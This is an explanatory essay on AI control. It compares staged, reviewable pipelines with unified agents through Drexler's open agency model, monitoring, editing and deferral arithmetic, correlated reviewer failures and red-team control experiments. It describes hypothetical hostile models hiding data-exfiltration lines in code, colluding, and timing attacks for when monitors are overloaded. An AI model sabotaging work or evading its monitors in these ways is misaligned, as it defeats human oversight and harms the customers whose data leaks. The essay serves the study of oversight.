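# What control experiments and related evidence show about the safety of staged, reviewable AI systems

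## The claim that staged, reviewable AI systems are safer

A staged AI system, or pipeline, divides the work of proposing, reviewing and carrying out actions among separate components, which pass records to one another. A unified agent is a single AI system that plans and acts in one continuous process. Both designs can run on the same language models and do the same jobs. Some researchers argue that the staged design is safer because it has checkpoints, where a person or another program can inspect, change or stop proposed work before it takes effect.

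The idea that staged, reviewable AI systems are safer predates today's AI agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler objected that studies of very advanced AI usually pictured a single rational mind with goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking about collections of AI services instead. Much of the argument since then has relied on analogies. Control experiments, in which researchers test safeguards by making a model act as a deliberate adversary, now provide measurements for parts of it. But measurements can support or weaken a claim only if the claim is specific enough, and "staged systems are safer" is not yet specific enough.

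### One repair, two designs

Suppose a company sells subscriptions online, and its billing software charges some customers twice when the payment page times out. The company asks an AI to fix this.

If the AI is a unified agent, it receives the instruction and access to the code and works in a loop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), an article that compares AI agents with brains, describes the usual mechanism. An ordinary program around the model, called the runtime, assembles a prompt from the goal, the available tools and the results so far. The model writes out its reasoning and names an action. The runtime executes the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition holds. The agent uses this loop to read the payment code, settle on a cause, rewrite a file, run the tests and release the new version. The company sees a finished repair,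 and if the agent also added six lines that copy customer records to an outside server, the company finds out later, if at all.

In a staged system, several models each propose a way to fix the fault, and other models criticise the proposals. An engineer picks a proposal. A coding model then writes the change, with permission to edit only the payment files, and a reviewer reads it. A release program gives the new version to one customer in a hundred while a monitoring program counts double payments. Each step leaves a record, and everyone who reads one has a chance to notice the six extra lines.

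There is no sharp line between the designs, because even a unified agent has a runtime that determines which tools exist, what the model may access and when it must stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* therefore compares systems by how much of the control sits inside the learned model and how much sits outside it, in software and institutions. It also predicts that as developers train agents on the outcomes of long tasks, tool choice, stopping decisions and error recovery will move into the model, leaving outsiders fewer places to intervene. A product could still look like a pipeline while this happens, so a diagram with many boxes is weak evidence that control remains outside the model.

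### Drexler's open agency model

Drexler uses the term "open agency" for a design that separates planning, evaluating, choosing and acting. He described it in a short 2023 essay and went through the roles again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

Generative models compete to produce plans and critiques, and most of their output is discarded. In the billing case, five models might each draft a repair and criticise the other four drafts. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in them. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan as small tasks, each with a budget and a schedule. One agent writes the change, another updates the tests, and a third handles the release. Other systems track budgets, milestones and legal compliance and report to people, who can then revise the plan.

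Drexler contrasts this with what he calls the unitary agent, which is the unified agent of the billing example with the ambitions of a science-fiction villain:

| | Unified agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sit inside the agent and by default include seeking power | Arrive as prompts to several models, which return several plans |
| Plans | Sit inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Exist as documents; independent evaluators help to select among them |
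| Actions | Come from the agent itself, possibly against opposition | Come in small steps from various task-specific agents |
| Control | People confront a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors and evaluators guide revisions of the plan |

The comparison is lopsided because it sets a unified agent that has gone wrong beside an open agency that works as intended. One commenter on the 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* made this complaint, arguing that a company could also give a unified agent a time limit, a budget and a human gatekeeper. The complaint is fair, and it affects how to interpret any experiment. If a pipeline with a human reviewer does better than an agent without one, the improvement may come from the reviewer rather than the division into stages.

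Drexler expects plans to be readable because other components have to act on them, so the plan must exist in some form outside the model that wrote it. He adds that evaluators can reject a plan whose author explains it poorly. These arguments hold well for the content of a plan but less well for the motive behind it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible story composed after the fact. A proposal to "add a check for duplicate payments" may be clear and still leave out the six lines. The reviewer can rely on the code, because that is what will run.

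Drexler writes that the open agency model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill the roles, and that division of labour does not imply division of competence. Large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. For example, one powerful model could propose the billing repair, criticise it and write the code, in separate sessions with separate instructions and permissions.

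By Drexler's own account, this flexibility can make it easier for components to collude, meaning that they cooperate to deceive the people in charge. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints his 2019 list of conditions that affect collusion. It is easy when there are few actors, when a partial conspiracy is enough, when the actors are alike, when they can talk freely, and when they interact repeatedly and can see each other's moves. It is hard when there are many actors with different histories and opposed objectives, when a single defector can spoil the plot, and when information flows only through narrow channels. A company that uses three copies of one model in three roles can still restrict what the copies tell each other, but it gives up the diversity that makes collusion harder. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later summary of his views, says that trustworthiness comes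 from structure and not from guarantees about every component, but how trustworthy a structure is depends a good deal on which models fill its roles.

Drexler does not recommend the design for everything. Unified agents may be efficient and harmless at narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as playing board games or driving. Open agency suits work like building a factory or developing a drug, where people would divide the labour anyway, though he thinks the same pattern also fits mundane tasks such as travel planning. Repairing billing software falls somewhere in between, because the job is small but a mistake affects every customer's bank account.

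### Monitoring, editing and deferral

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so most proposals give much of the reviewing at checkpoints to AI. Because the AI reviewer might itself be unsafe, proposals usually divide models into two classes. An untrusted model might work against its operators and is usually the stronger of the two. A trusted model is one that operators assume does not work against them, usually because it is weaker. A trusted model can still be incompetent, so it may miss an attack or ruin a good repair.

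Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), gives two reasons a weaker model might be able to judge a stronger one. Checking work can be easier than producing it, and operators can run many copies of the weaker model, give it more time or cut the job into pieces. But he doubts that these advantages go very far, and gives the example of a giant team of average online gig workers trying to evaluate research in string theory.

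Suppose an untrusted model submits a forty-line change to the billing code. Thirty-four lines fix the double payments, and six send customer records outside the company. The company has three basic ways to respond.

In monitoring, a reviewer scores the proposed work, and suspicious items are blocked or examined more closely. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, describes the common form, in which a trusted model assigns a suspicion score and sends high-scoring work to a human auditor. Suppose the company examines anything that scores above 0.6. If the trusted model gives the change 0.8, an engineer opens it and finds the six lines. If the lines resemble ordinary logging and the change scores 0.3, all forty go into the product without an engineer's review. The survey rates this approach as only partly effective against subtle sabotage. *An Approach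 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends layering monitors, with a cheap one for all outputs and a more capable, more expensive one for suspicious or unclear cases. It also recommends treating the model much like an employee who might be a spy, by limiting its access and logging what it does.

With editing, a reviewer changes the proposed work before anyone uses it. The trusted model might keep the check for duplicate payments and delete the six lines because the repair does not need them. The advantage is that it does not have to determine whether the lines are malicious. According to the survey, editing is significantly safer than flagging alone. However, the trusted model is a weaker programmer than the model whose code it edits, so it may delete a line that looks unnecessary but is the actual repair.

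Deferral means giving the case to a trusted model or a person instead of letting the untrusted model complete it. The company discards all forty lines, and an engineer or the trusted model fixes the fault from scratch. None of the untrusted model's code reaches the product, but the company also gets no benefit from that model's skill. If it defers every case, it gains nothing from having the stronger model.

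These responses also differ in how far they steer the work. Another commenter on Drexler's essay used information theory to make the point. Picking one of *n* proposals conveys at most log₂ *n* bits about what one wants. Even a company that chose among four billion proposals would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes, so nearly all the detail comes from whoever wrote the proposals. The commenter concluded that repeated feedback would do more than selection. By the same reasoning, a monitor that only approves or blocks conveys at most one bit per item. It can stop a bad repair without being able to supply a better one, whereas an editor can at least replace some of the detail.

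Engineers of vehicles and aircraft have worked with a similar split for years. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs beside a simple, carefully verified one. Designers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always take over and keep the machine safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes this outright switch, which resembles deferral, from methods that correct the control signal gradually, which resemble editing. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), filters that correct the signal can make it chatter back and forth. A Simplex design limits the high-performance controller to the proven safe region of the backup controller.

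The precedent is encouraging but applies only partly to language models, because a trusted model is assumed to be safe, whereas a verified controller has a proof. The idea of a recovery region still applies. If a company releases a faulty update to one customer in a hundred, it can recover by restoring the old version and refunding the money. But if customer records are sent to an outside server, restoring a backup won't undo the leak. A checkpoint is therefore most valuable just before a step that can't be reversed.

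### The alignment problem inside a component

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend, even when it could get away with doing something else. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, thinks staging only moves the problem. In a 2022 review of other people's research plans, he wrote a short dialogue with an imaginary Drexler, warning readers that he was probably misunderstanding the real one. Soares argued that if an AI is split into separate services, either none of them captures "the heart of intelligence" and the system can't do the hard jobs, or one of them does and the whole alignment problem remains within that service.

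The billing fault is too easy a problem to show how much this matters. Suppose the company asks for a new payment system that can withstand attackers cleverer than its own engineers. The component that designs the system must understand attackers, the company's defences and the places where its staff fail to look, so it would also know how to hide a weakness in the design. Everything that seemed worrying about the unified agent now applies to the proposer.

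When the passage came up in a later discussion, Drexler answered that his argument does not assume limits on intelligence. He argues that collusion is fragile, even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that are quite natural to set up. He can therefore agree with Soares that a component is dangerous but deny that the system would let it do harm, because the proposer can only propose, sees only what the operators show it, and must get its plan past critics that are trained differently and rewarded for finding flaws.

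Soares is arguably right that someone still has to worry about the component, but he has not shown that review fails to contain it.

 How often it fails is something one can count, by putting a hostile model in the proposer's chair and recording what reaches the product.

Joe Carlsmith, who discusses open agency as a route to more transparent AI, also worries that the components might coordinate or that one might go wrong by itself. He offers two remedies. Operators could build the system from parts too limited to plot anything, as in a corporation staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4 whose every memo people can read. That helps with the billing fault, but Soares's dilemma still applies to the harder job. Or operators could use capable parts, test whether the written records really drive the system's behaviour, and close off other ways for the parts to communicate.

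Soares also expects AI systems without such divisions to gain abilities so quickly that they cause a catastrophe before the careful, divided systems can prevent it. No experiment on pipelines can settle this objection, because it depends on what other developers will build. Carlsmith raises a related but milder commercial concern, which he calls a tax. A system that must do its important thinking in readable form will probably be slower or more expensive than one that need not. He expects the tax to be significant and thinks it will sometimes be worth accepting. In the comments on Drexler's essay, one defender of open agency guessed that the design would need 10 to 20 times the hardware to run.

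### Organisations that defend their goals

The other main objection does not assume that any component is malicious. Drexler argues that a goal-driven agent may resist attempts to change its goals, whereas a planning model takes its goal from the prompt. The commenter who complained about the lopsided comparison replied that this does not follow for the system as a whole. Good people can make up a bad corporation, and the goals of corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies are notoriously hard to change even though each consists of many parts.

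The billing pipeline could develop the same problem. Suppose the company keeps whichever proposers get the most plans approved, and the evaluators favour plans with few reported risks. Plans that mention risks lose out, and after a year the remaining proposers rarely mention any, although no component has lied or conspired. If the company notices and asks for a plan to reform the pipeline, the same proposers respond and the same evaluators mark down the most candid answer.

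Drexler would reply by pointing to the same institutions. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats human organisations as the model to copy, because authority, delegation, accountability and review let fallible people carry out enormous projects. AI components could be more stable and more limited than employees with careers to advance. Their tasks have budgets and end dates, and sensible plans allow for revision. Carlsmith also finds the comparison with a corporation hopeful, because some of a corporation's reasoning is in memos that outsiders can read, but this helps only if the memos reflect what actually drives its decisions.

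These are reasons to think that people could correct such a system if they noticed the need, but they do not show that it will stay easy to correct. The argument about collusion does not help, since the example involves none. This objection therefore has the weaker reply of the two. In the comment thread, the two sides addressed different questions. A defender of the model pointed out that a deceptive component leaves a trail in the logs, and that people will stop using it once they catch it. The critic answered that he was assuming the components were honest and asking whether the overall system was aligned.

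*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how a command can pass a vehicle's safety filter and still make it impossible to finish the journey within the remaining budget. These filters mostly check whether the immediate manoeuvre will make the car hit something or leave the road. A reviewer who reads one software change at a time can similarly miss how that change affects the overall goal.

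### Four claims to test

"Staged systems are safer" therefore bundles together at least four claims. Any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Review catches harm. The relevant figure is the miss rate, the share of harmful items that a reviewer lets through, and it has to stay low when the author of the work is trying to get past the reviewer and not merely being careless.

2. The cost is acceptable. A reviewer who blocks everything never misses. One also needs the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks or flags, and the usefulness of the system, the share of legitimate work that still gets done.

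3. Reviewers fail independently. If two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten, and their misses have nothing to do with each other, one in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same changes, the second reviewer adds nothing but expense.

4. The safety of the parts carries over to the whole. Tests of a proposer, a critic and a monitor one by one cannot establish this. Somebody has to run the complete pipeline, preferably against a unified agent with the same budget, the same permissions and the same human gatekeeper.

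## The arithmetic of monitoring, editing and deferral

A few rates are enough to calculate how much harm a checkpoint stops and how much burden it adds. Suppose the billing company's untrusted model proposes 10,000 actions in a month, 10 of them harmful. A trusted model scores every action, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1%. These numbers and all the company's figures below are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse.

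### Misses and false alarms

The monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions, so it prevents 80% of the attempted harm. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 100. The engineer who reviews the flagged actions therefore gets about 108, of which about 100 are harmless.

That ratio arises because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by a thousand to one, so even a monitor that clears 99% of harmless work raises far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects computer break-ins. The example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms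 to be real. If it caught only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so whether people can believe an alarm depends far more on false alarms than on misses. At one false alarm per thousand, Axelsson put the share of real alarms at around 2% and expected that nobody would still be paying attention.

Boredom could affect the company's engineer too. If it leads them to approve a quarter of the harmful items they open, the checkpoint stops 6 harmful actions instead of 8, and its overall miss rate doubles to 40%. Even then, the engineer catches far more with the monitor than they would by checking actions at random. An engineer who opened 108 of the 10,000 actions at random would find a harmful one only about once every nine months.

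The company can also move the threshold above which it examines an action. At five minutes per item, its choices might look like this:

| Examine scores above | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1¼ hours |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 9 hours |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 999 | 84 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 takes under three hours of engineers' time for each extra harmful action caught, and lowering it again to 0.3 takes 50 hours for each. If the company has no engineer to spare and blocks whatever the monitor flags, it loses 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its legitimate work at thresholds of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively.

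Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve of the share of harm caught against the false alarm rate. At one end the monitor flags nothing, and at the other it flags everything. The company can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but it needs a better monitor to raise the whole curve. Two monitors are therefore comparable only at the same false alarm rate or the same number of flags.

In practice, the review budget determines the threshold. A company whose engineer has nine hours a month for this work ends up with a threshold of 0.6 and therefore a 20% miss rate. If the untrusted model doubles its output to 20,000 actions, the same threshold produces 216 flags, and the engineer can review only half of them in nine hours. The company must then raise the threshold, find more reviewers or block half the flagged actions unread. Raising the threshold increases the miss rate, even though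 the monitor and the engineer perform as well as before.

### Deferral

The amount of work lost to deferral depends on how much less the trusted model or a person gets done. Suppose the untrusted model completes 80% of the company's tasks and the trusted model completes 50%. If the company defers a tenth of the tasks at random, it completes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. If it defers half, it completes 65%. Random deferral therefore gives a straight line between the two success rates, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses as a baseline for cleverer deferral rules.

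The cleverer rules come from a branch of machine learning known as learning to defer. As *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes it, a routing rule sends each task either to a model or to a person, and the person usually has to decide only a small fraction. An obvious rule is to defer the hard cases, but a lot depends on who finds them hard. The cost of deferral is the share of tasks deferred, multiplied by the gap between the two success rates *on those tasks*. Here are four ways to choose a tenth of the company's tasks:

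| Deferred tasks | Untrusted model would complete | Replacement completes | Company completes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Hard for both models | 30% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Hard only for the trusted model | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Hard for the untrusted model, easy for a person | 30% | 90% | 86% |

Deferring tasks that both models find hard is barely better than deferring at random, because the trusted model fails at nearly all of them. In the last row, the company does better than the untrusted model would alone. Those cases might be refund disputes that depend on a phone call the model had no access to.

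The most accurate rule is therefore to use whichever option is less likely to get each task wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves a version of this rule for several experts. The rule requires estimates of how likely each option is to be wrong, and a common shortcut is to defer whenever the first model has low confidence in its answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that this shortcut often performs as well as more elaborate methods, and analyses where it falls short. One weakness, visible in the table, is that the first model's confidence gives no information about whether the replacement would do better.

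The shortcut has a worse problem for safety, because a hostile model could report high confidence in its harmful work. The company would then defer only the unintended failures. Random deferral avoids this problem but helps little. Deferring a tenth of the tasks at random removes one of the ten harmful actions and results in about 300 fewer completed tasks.

Deferring tasks according to the access they require works better than either. Perhaps only 5% of the tasks require permission to read customer records. If the company defers all of those and withholds the permission from the untrusted model, the model can't use that access to leak the records. If the gap on those tasks is the average 30 points, the company loses 1.5 points of usefulness and ends at 78.5%. This approach depends on knowing in advance where serious harm could occur, which is easier for customer records than for a subtle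 weakness in the design of a new payment system.

Human time also limits how many tasks can be deferred. An engineer might check a flagged action in five minutes but need an hour to do the task from scratch, so the nine hours that cover 108 reviews would cover only nine deferrals. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this kind of congestion in a setting where the system must also learn the language model's accuracy from delayed human feedback on only some cases.

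### Editing

To judge an editor, the company needs to know how much harm it removes, how much it leaves in and how much good work it spoils. Suppose the trusted model rewrites all 10,000 actions, removing the harm from 9 of the 10 harmful ones and breaking 3% of the harmless ones. One harmful action gets through, compared with 2 under the monitor, but the editing breaks about 300 harmless ones.

A repair that the editor has damaged is harder to notice than one that has been blocked, because it goes into the product looking finished, while a blocked repair sits in a queue until someone asks about it. Ordinary software maintenance carries a similar risk. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the latest fix to a program may make it less reliable. The company can catch some of the damage by running tests after each edit. But if it restores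 the untrusted model's original whenever an edited version fails, it brings back the risk that the edit was meant to remove.

Editing only the actions the monitor flags breaks far fewer harmless ones. The editor handles 108 actions, of which 8 are harmful and 100 harmless. If it removes harm at the same 90% rate, it cleans 7.2 of the harmful actions on average and breaks 3 of the harmless ones.

| Response | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions lost or damaged | Engineer's time |
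|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flag | 2 | 100 | None |
| Engineer checks every flag | 2 | None | 9 hours |
| Edit everything | 1 | 300 | None |
| Edit every flag | 2.8 | 3 | None |

The second row assumes an engineer who never makes a mistake, so its results look better than they would in practice. Among the automatic responses, editing the flagged work allows 0.8 more harmful actions than blocking it, but preserves 97 harmless actions that blocking would stop. The better choice depends on how bad a harmful action is. The company should probably edit if each one double-charges a customer, but it should block if each one could expose every customer's records.

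### One decisive act and many small ones

A 20% miss rate can mean very different risks. If the hostile model tries to leak 10,000 customer records in one action, it succeeds one time in five, and the expected loss is 2,000 records.

Now suppose the model can send only 1,000 records at a time and needs ten actions. If the monitor blocks the actions it catches and the company keeps using the model, two of the ten get through on average, and the expected loss is again 2,000 records. If the company instead withdraws the model after the first caught action, the expected number of successes falls to 0.25 (0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ and so on), and the expected loss falls to about 250 records. The monitor is the same in both cases, so the eightfold improvement comes from how people respond to an alarm, and it disappears if they treat the first caught action as an innocent mistake.

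Some plans fail unless every step succeeds. If a plan needs ten steps and each independently has a 0.2 chance of going undetected, the chance that all ten get through is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. That figure is too optimistic to rely on because the steps of one plan tend to resemble each other. If whatever hides the first step also hides the other nine, the chance is one in five.

A poor monitor can also be useful if it has several chances to catch the same harm. Each of Axelsson's intrusions touches about ten records, so a monitor that missed 90% of such records would still catch at least one in 65% of the intrusions, if the misses were independent. A cheap, mediocre check that runs often may therefore be adequate for harm that builds up slowly, where even an alarm after the event is useful, but the company has only one chance to catch a single irreversible act.

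### Two reviewers

A company that dislikes a 10% miss rate may add another reviewer with the same rate and hope for 1%. To see when this works, give each reviewer a score of 1 when it misses a harmful item and 0 when it catches it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the chance that both miss is the average of the product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

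chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance of the misses.

The covariance of two reviewers' misses is their correlation multiplied by √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the reviewers' miss rates. If both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. If the misses are independent, the covariance is zero and 1% of harmful items get past both reviewers. If the correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.045 and 5.5% get past both. The second reviewer then catches only 45% of the harmful items the first one missed, although it catches 90% of harmful items overall.

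Software engineers reached this formula in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. Advocates hoped that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why writing them separately doesn't guarantee this. They gave each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input that comes up in use is equally hard. Otherwise, separately written programs fail together more often than independence would predict.

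The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose that 900 of 1,100 harmful changes are so crude that every reviewer catches them, and that each of two reviewers independently misses 55% of the other 200. Each reviewer then misses 110 changes, or 10% of the total. Both miss 55% of 55% of the 200, which is about 60 changes, or 5.5% of the total. The correlation between their misses is again 0.5, even though they exchanged no information and had no shared plan, because some harmful changes are harder to see than others.

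Littlewood and colleagues give a small, deliberately contrived example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, more than a hundred times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each input then has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For example, one reviewer might miss 20% of data theft and no payment fraud, while another misses 20% of payment fraud and no data theft. If the company faces equal amounts of both, each reviewer misses 10% of cases, but at least one of them catches every case. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone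 could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they thought that using different methods would usually bring at least some benefit.

The theory doesn't give the size of the effect, which Knight and Leveson (1986) measured in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which then ran all 27 on a million random cases. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

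Programs written at different universities shared faults, so the students' surroundings do not explain the overlap. Several students made mistakes in the same geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form has one of two values, and more than one student remembered only one of them. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson formed every possible trio from the 27 programs and took majority votes, the trios were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Majority voting by three cut the average number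 of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program, but not a mistake that many agents shared, which was to draw the wrong kind of circle around three points. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests such overlap more widely, with twelve language models and 224 problems.

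These experiments concern programs with accidental faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the formula to deliberate attacks, with two intrusion detectors in place of two programs. They expected the detectors to miss attacks more often than the programs failed, because a detection method has natural blind spots as well as bugs. But designers can often identify those blind spots and choose two detectors that complement each other.

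Choosing the most different pair of reviewers can be a mistake, though. If two good reviewers each miss 10% of harmful items and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 5.5%. If one of them is replaced by a reviewer that misses 60% but whose misses are independent of the other's, the pair jointly miss 6%. An extra reviewer also adds false alarms, as Littlewood and Strigini note. If each flags 1% of harmless actions and the company acts on either flag, the engineer may face almost 200 false alarms instead of 100. With only nine hours available, the company would have to raise both thresholds and would lose some of the safety gain.

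### Average and worst-case miss rates

All the miss rates so far are averages over some mixture of harmful actions. An average is appropriate for accidents, which happen regardless of who is watching, but a hostile component may be able to act when the monitor is more likely to miss it.

A reviewer might miss 2% of harmful changes during nine hours of a ten-hour day and 82% during the last hour, when a queue builds up. Its average miss rate over the day is (9 × 2% + 82%) ÷ 10 = 10%. A careless model whose mistakes fall evenly across the day will get 10% of them past the reviewer, but a hostile model that waits for the last hour will succeed 82% of the time. A test that spread its attacks evenly over the day would measure only the 10% rate.

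Adding a wholly independent reviewer doesn't close the gap. If the added reviewer misses 10% at every hour, its constant miss rate means that its misses have no covariance with those of the original reviewer. The two then jointly miss exactly 1% over the whole day, but 8.2% in the last hour. If the added reviewer faces the same queue as the original, they jointly miss 67% in that hour.

How close the hostile model gets to the worst case depends on the information it has. If it can't tell one hour from another, its success rate returns to 10%. If it picks the last hour half the time and a quiet hour otherwise, it succeeds 42% of the time. This difference is a numerical reason for Drexler's narrow channels between components, because a proposer that cannot see the review queue, the monitor's scores or the outcomes of earlier proposals has less information for choosing when to attack.

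If a model waits, attempting harm once in 10,000 actions instead of ten times, the engineer will also see about 100 false alarms and, on average, less than one real alarm. Anyone who judges the monitor by its recent record will then be tempted to raise the threshold.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack, and for conditions such as heavy or light load, because attackers control the mix of attacks. They admit that nobody can know a detector's miss rate for every possible attack. Bishop and Strigini's *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* examines how badly two programs might fail together when the difficulty is only partly known. Without any such knowledge, we can safely assume only that two reviewers together miss no more than the better one misses alone.

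When reviewers can examine only some suspicious actions, a hostile model can exploit predictable choices about which ones they examine. Suppose there are two equally serious kinds of suspicious action and the engineer has time to examine one. If they always choose the one with the higher score, a hostile model that knows this can use the other and never be caught. Choosing by coin toss would catch half the attempts of either kind. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for fraud and intrusion alerts. The defender can investigate only a few alerts in each period, and the attacker knows the defender's policy and which alerts remain unexamined. The program alternates between finding the best attack on the current defence and the best defence against the attacks found so far, until it approaches a randomised policy that holds up against these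 attacks. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) takes a similar approach to database audits and allows for would-be violators who give up when the odds of detection are high enough.

Randomising inspections helps when a reviewer would catch a problem if it looked. In the model that Tong and colleagues use, an attack fails if someone investigates its alerts in time, so the defender only has to look in the right place. No inspection schedule will fix a reviewer that reads a change and still can't see what is wrong with it. Finding these weaknesses requires attacking the reviewer, and the highest miss rate found this way is only a lower limit on the true worst case, since a cleverer attacker might find a higher one.

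## Tests that assume one component is hostile

In a control experiment, researchers treat one component of an AI system as hostile, let it attempt some harm, and count how often the safeguards stop it. The model used as that component may be harmless in ordinary use. Researchers assume hostility because they have no dependable way to check a model's motives, and because a hostile model might behave well for months before doing anything measurable. If they waited for real sabotage, they would get very little data and get it too late.

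An attacker can seek out the cases a reviewer handles worst. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore says that anyone who argues that safeguards are adequate should assume that some models and users follow their "best available strategy" for causing a catastrophe. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, then tries to list those strategies and show that none of them works.

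If the red team fails, the operators have some protection regardless of the model's goals, but this result applies only to the attackers, tasks and safeguards tested. For example, if a monitor stopped 80% of attempted harm, that figure applies to that monitor at the threshold used, against that red team's attempts on those tasks.

### Two teams and two scores

Before the billing company lets an untrusted model change its payment code, it could split its testers into two teams. One team sets the safeguards by choosing the trusted model, the threshold for flagging work, and what happens to flagged work. The other team plays the untrusted model and tries to cause a harm the company has defined beforehand, such as a leak of customer records. The attackers should study the safeguards first, since a real hostile model might work them out for itself.

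The company then scores the arrangement twice. In the hostile runs, it measures the share of attempts at harm that fail. In the honest runs, the untrusted model does its best on ordinary tasks, and the company counts how many tasks the model still completes with the safeguards in place. Without the honest runs, the defending team could win by blocking everything.

Neither score means much by itself. Here are three arrangements, again with invented figures:

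| Arrangement | Attempted harm that fails | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model, no review | 30% | 80% |
| Untrusted model, monitor blocks what it flags | 80% | 79% |
| Trusted model alone | 100%, by assumption | 50% |

With no review, 30 of every 100 attempts fail because the attacker makes mistakes. The monitor raises the number of failures to 80 (second row), so it stops 50 of the 70 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, or 71%. It also lowers the share of tasks completed by one percentage point.

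Using the trusted model alone shows what the company could achieve without taking the risk. A pipeline that completed 48% of tasks would be pointless, however safe, because the trusted model completes 50% by itself. However, the trusted model's perfect safety score is an assumption that no hostile run tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap.

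This section reports the results of published control experiments but not the methods of attack. Casper and Mindermann conclude that monitoring is highly useful and nearly universal among leading AI systems, but that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. Editing and deferral also need to be scored on both safety and usefulness, since an editor can spoil good work and deferral gives up the untrusted model's skill.

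This is reason to believe that monitoring is better than no review, but it doesn't provide a miss rate that the billing company could use for its own monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### From reviewed models to staged systems

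The second row of the table differs from the first only in the monitor, so the comparison measures the effect of review, not of dividing up the work. A unified agent could have the same monitor, with the runtime holding each action until the monitor has scored it.

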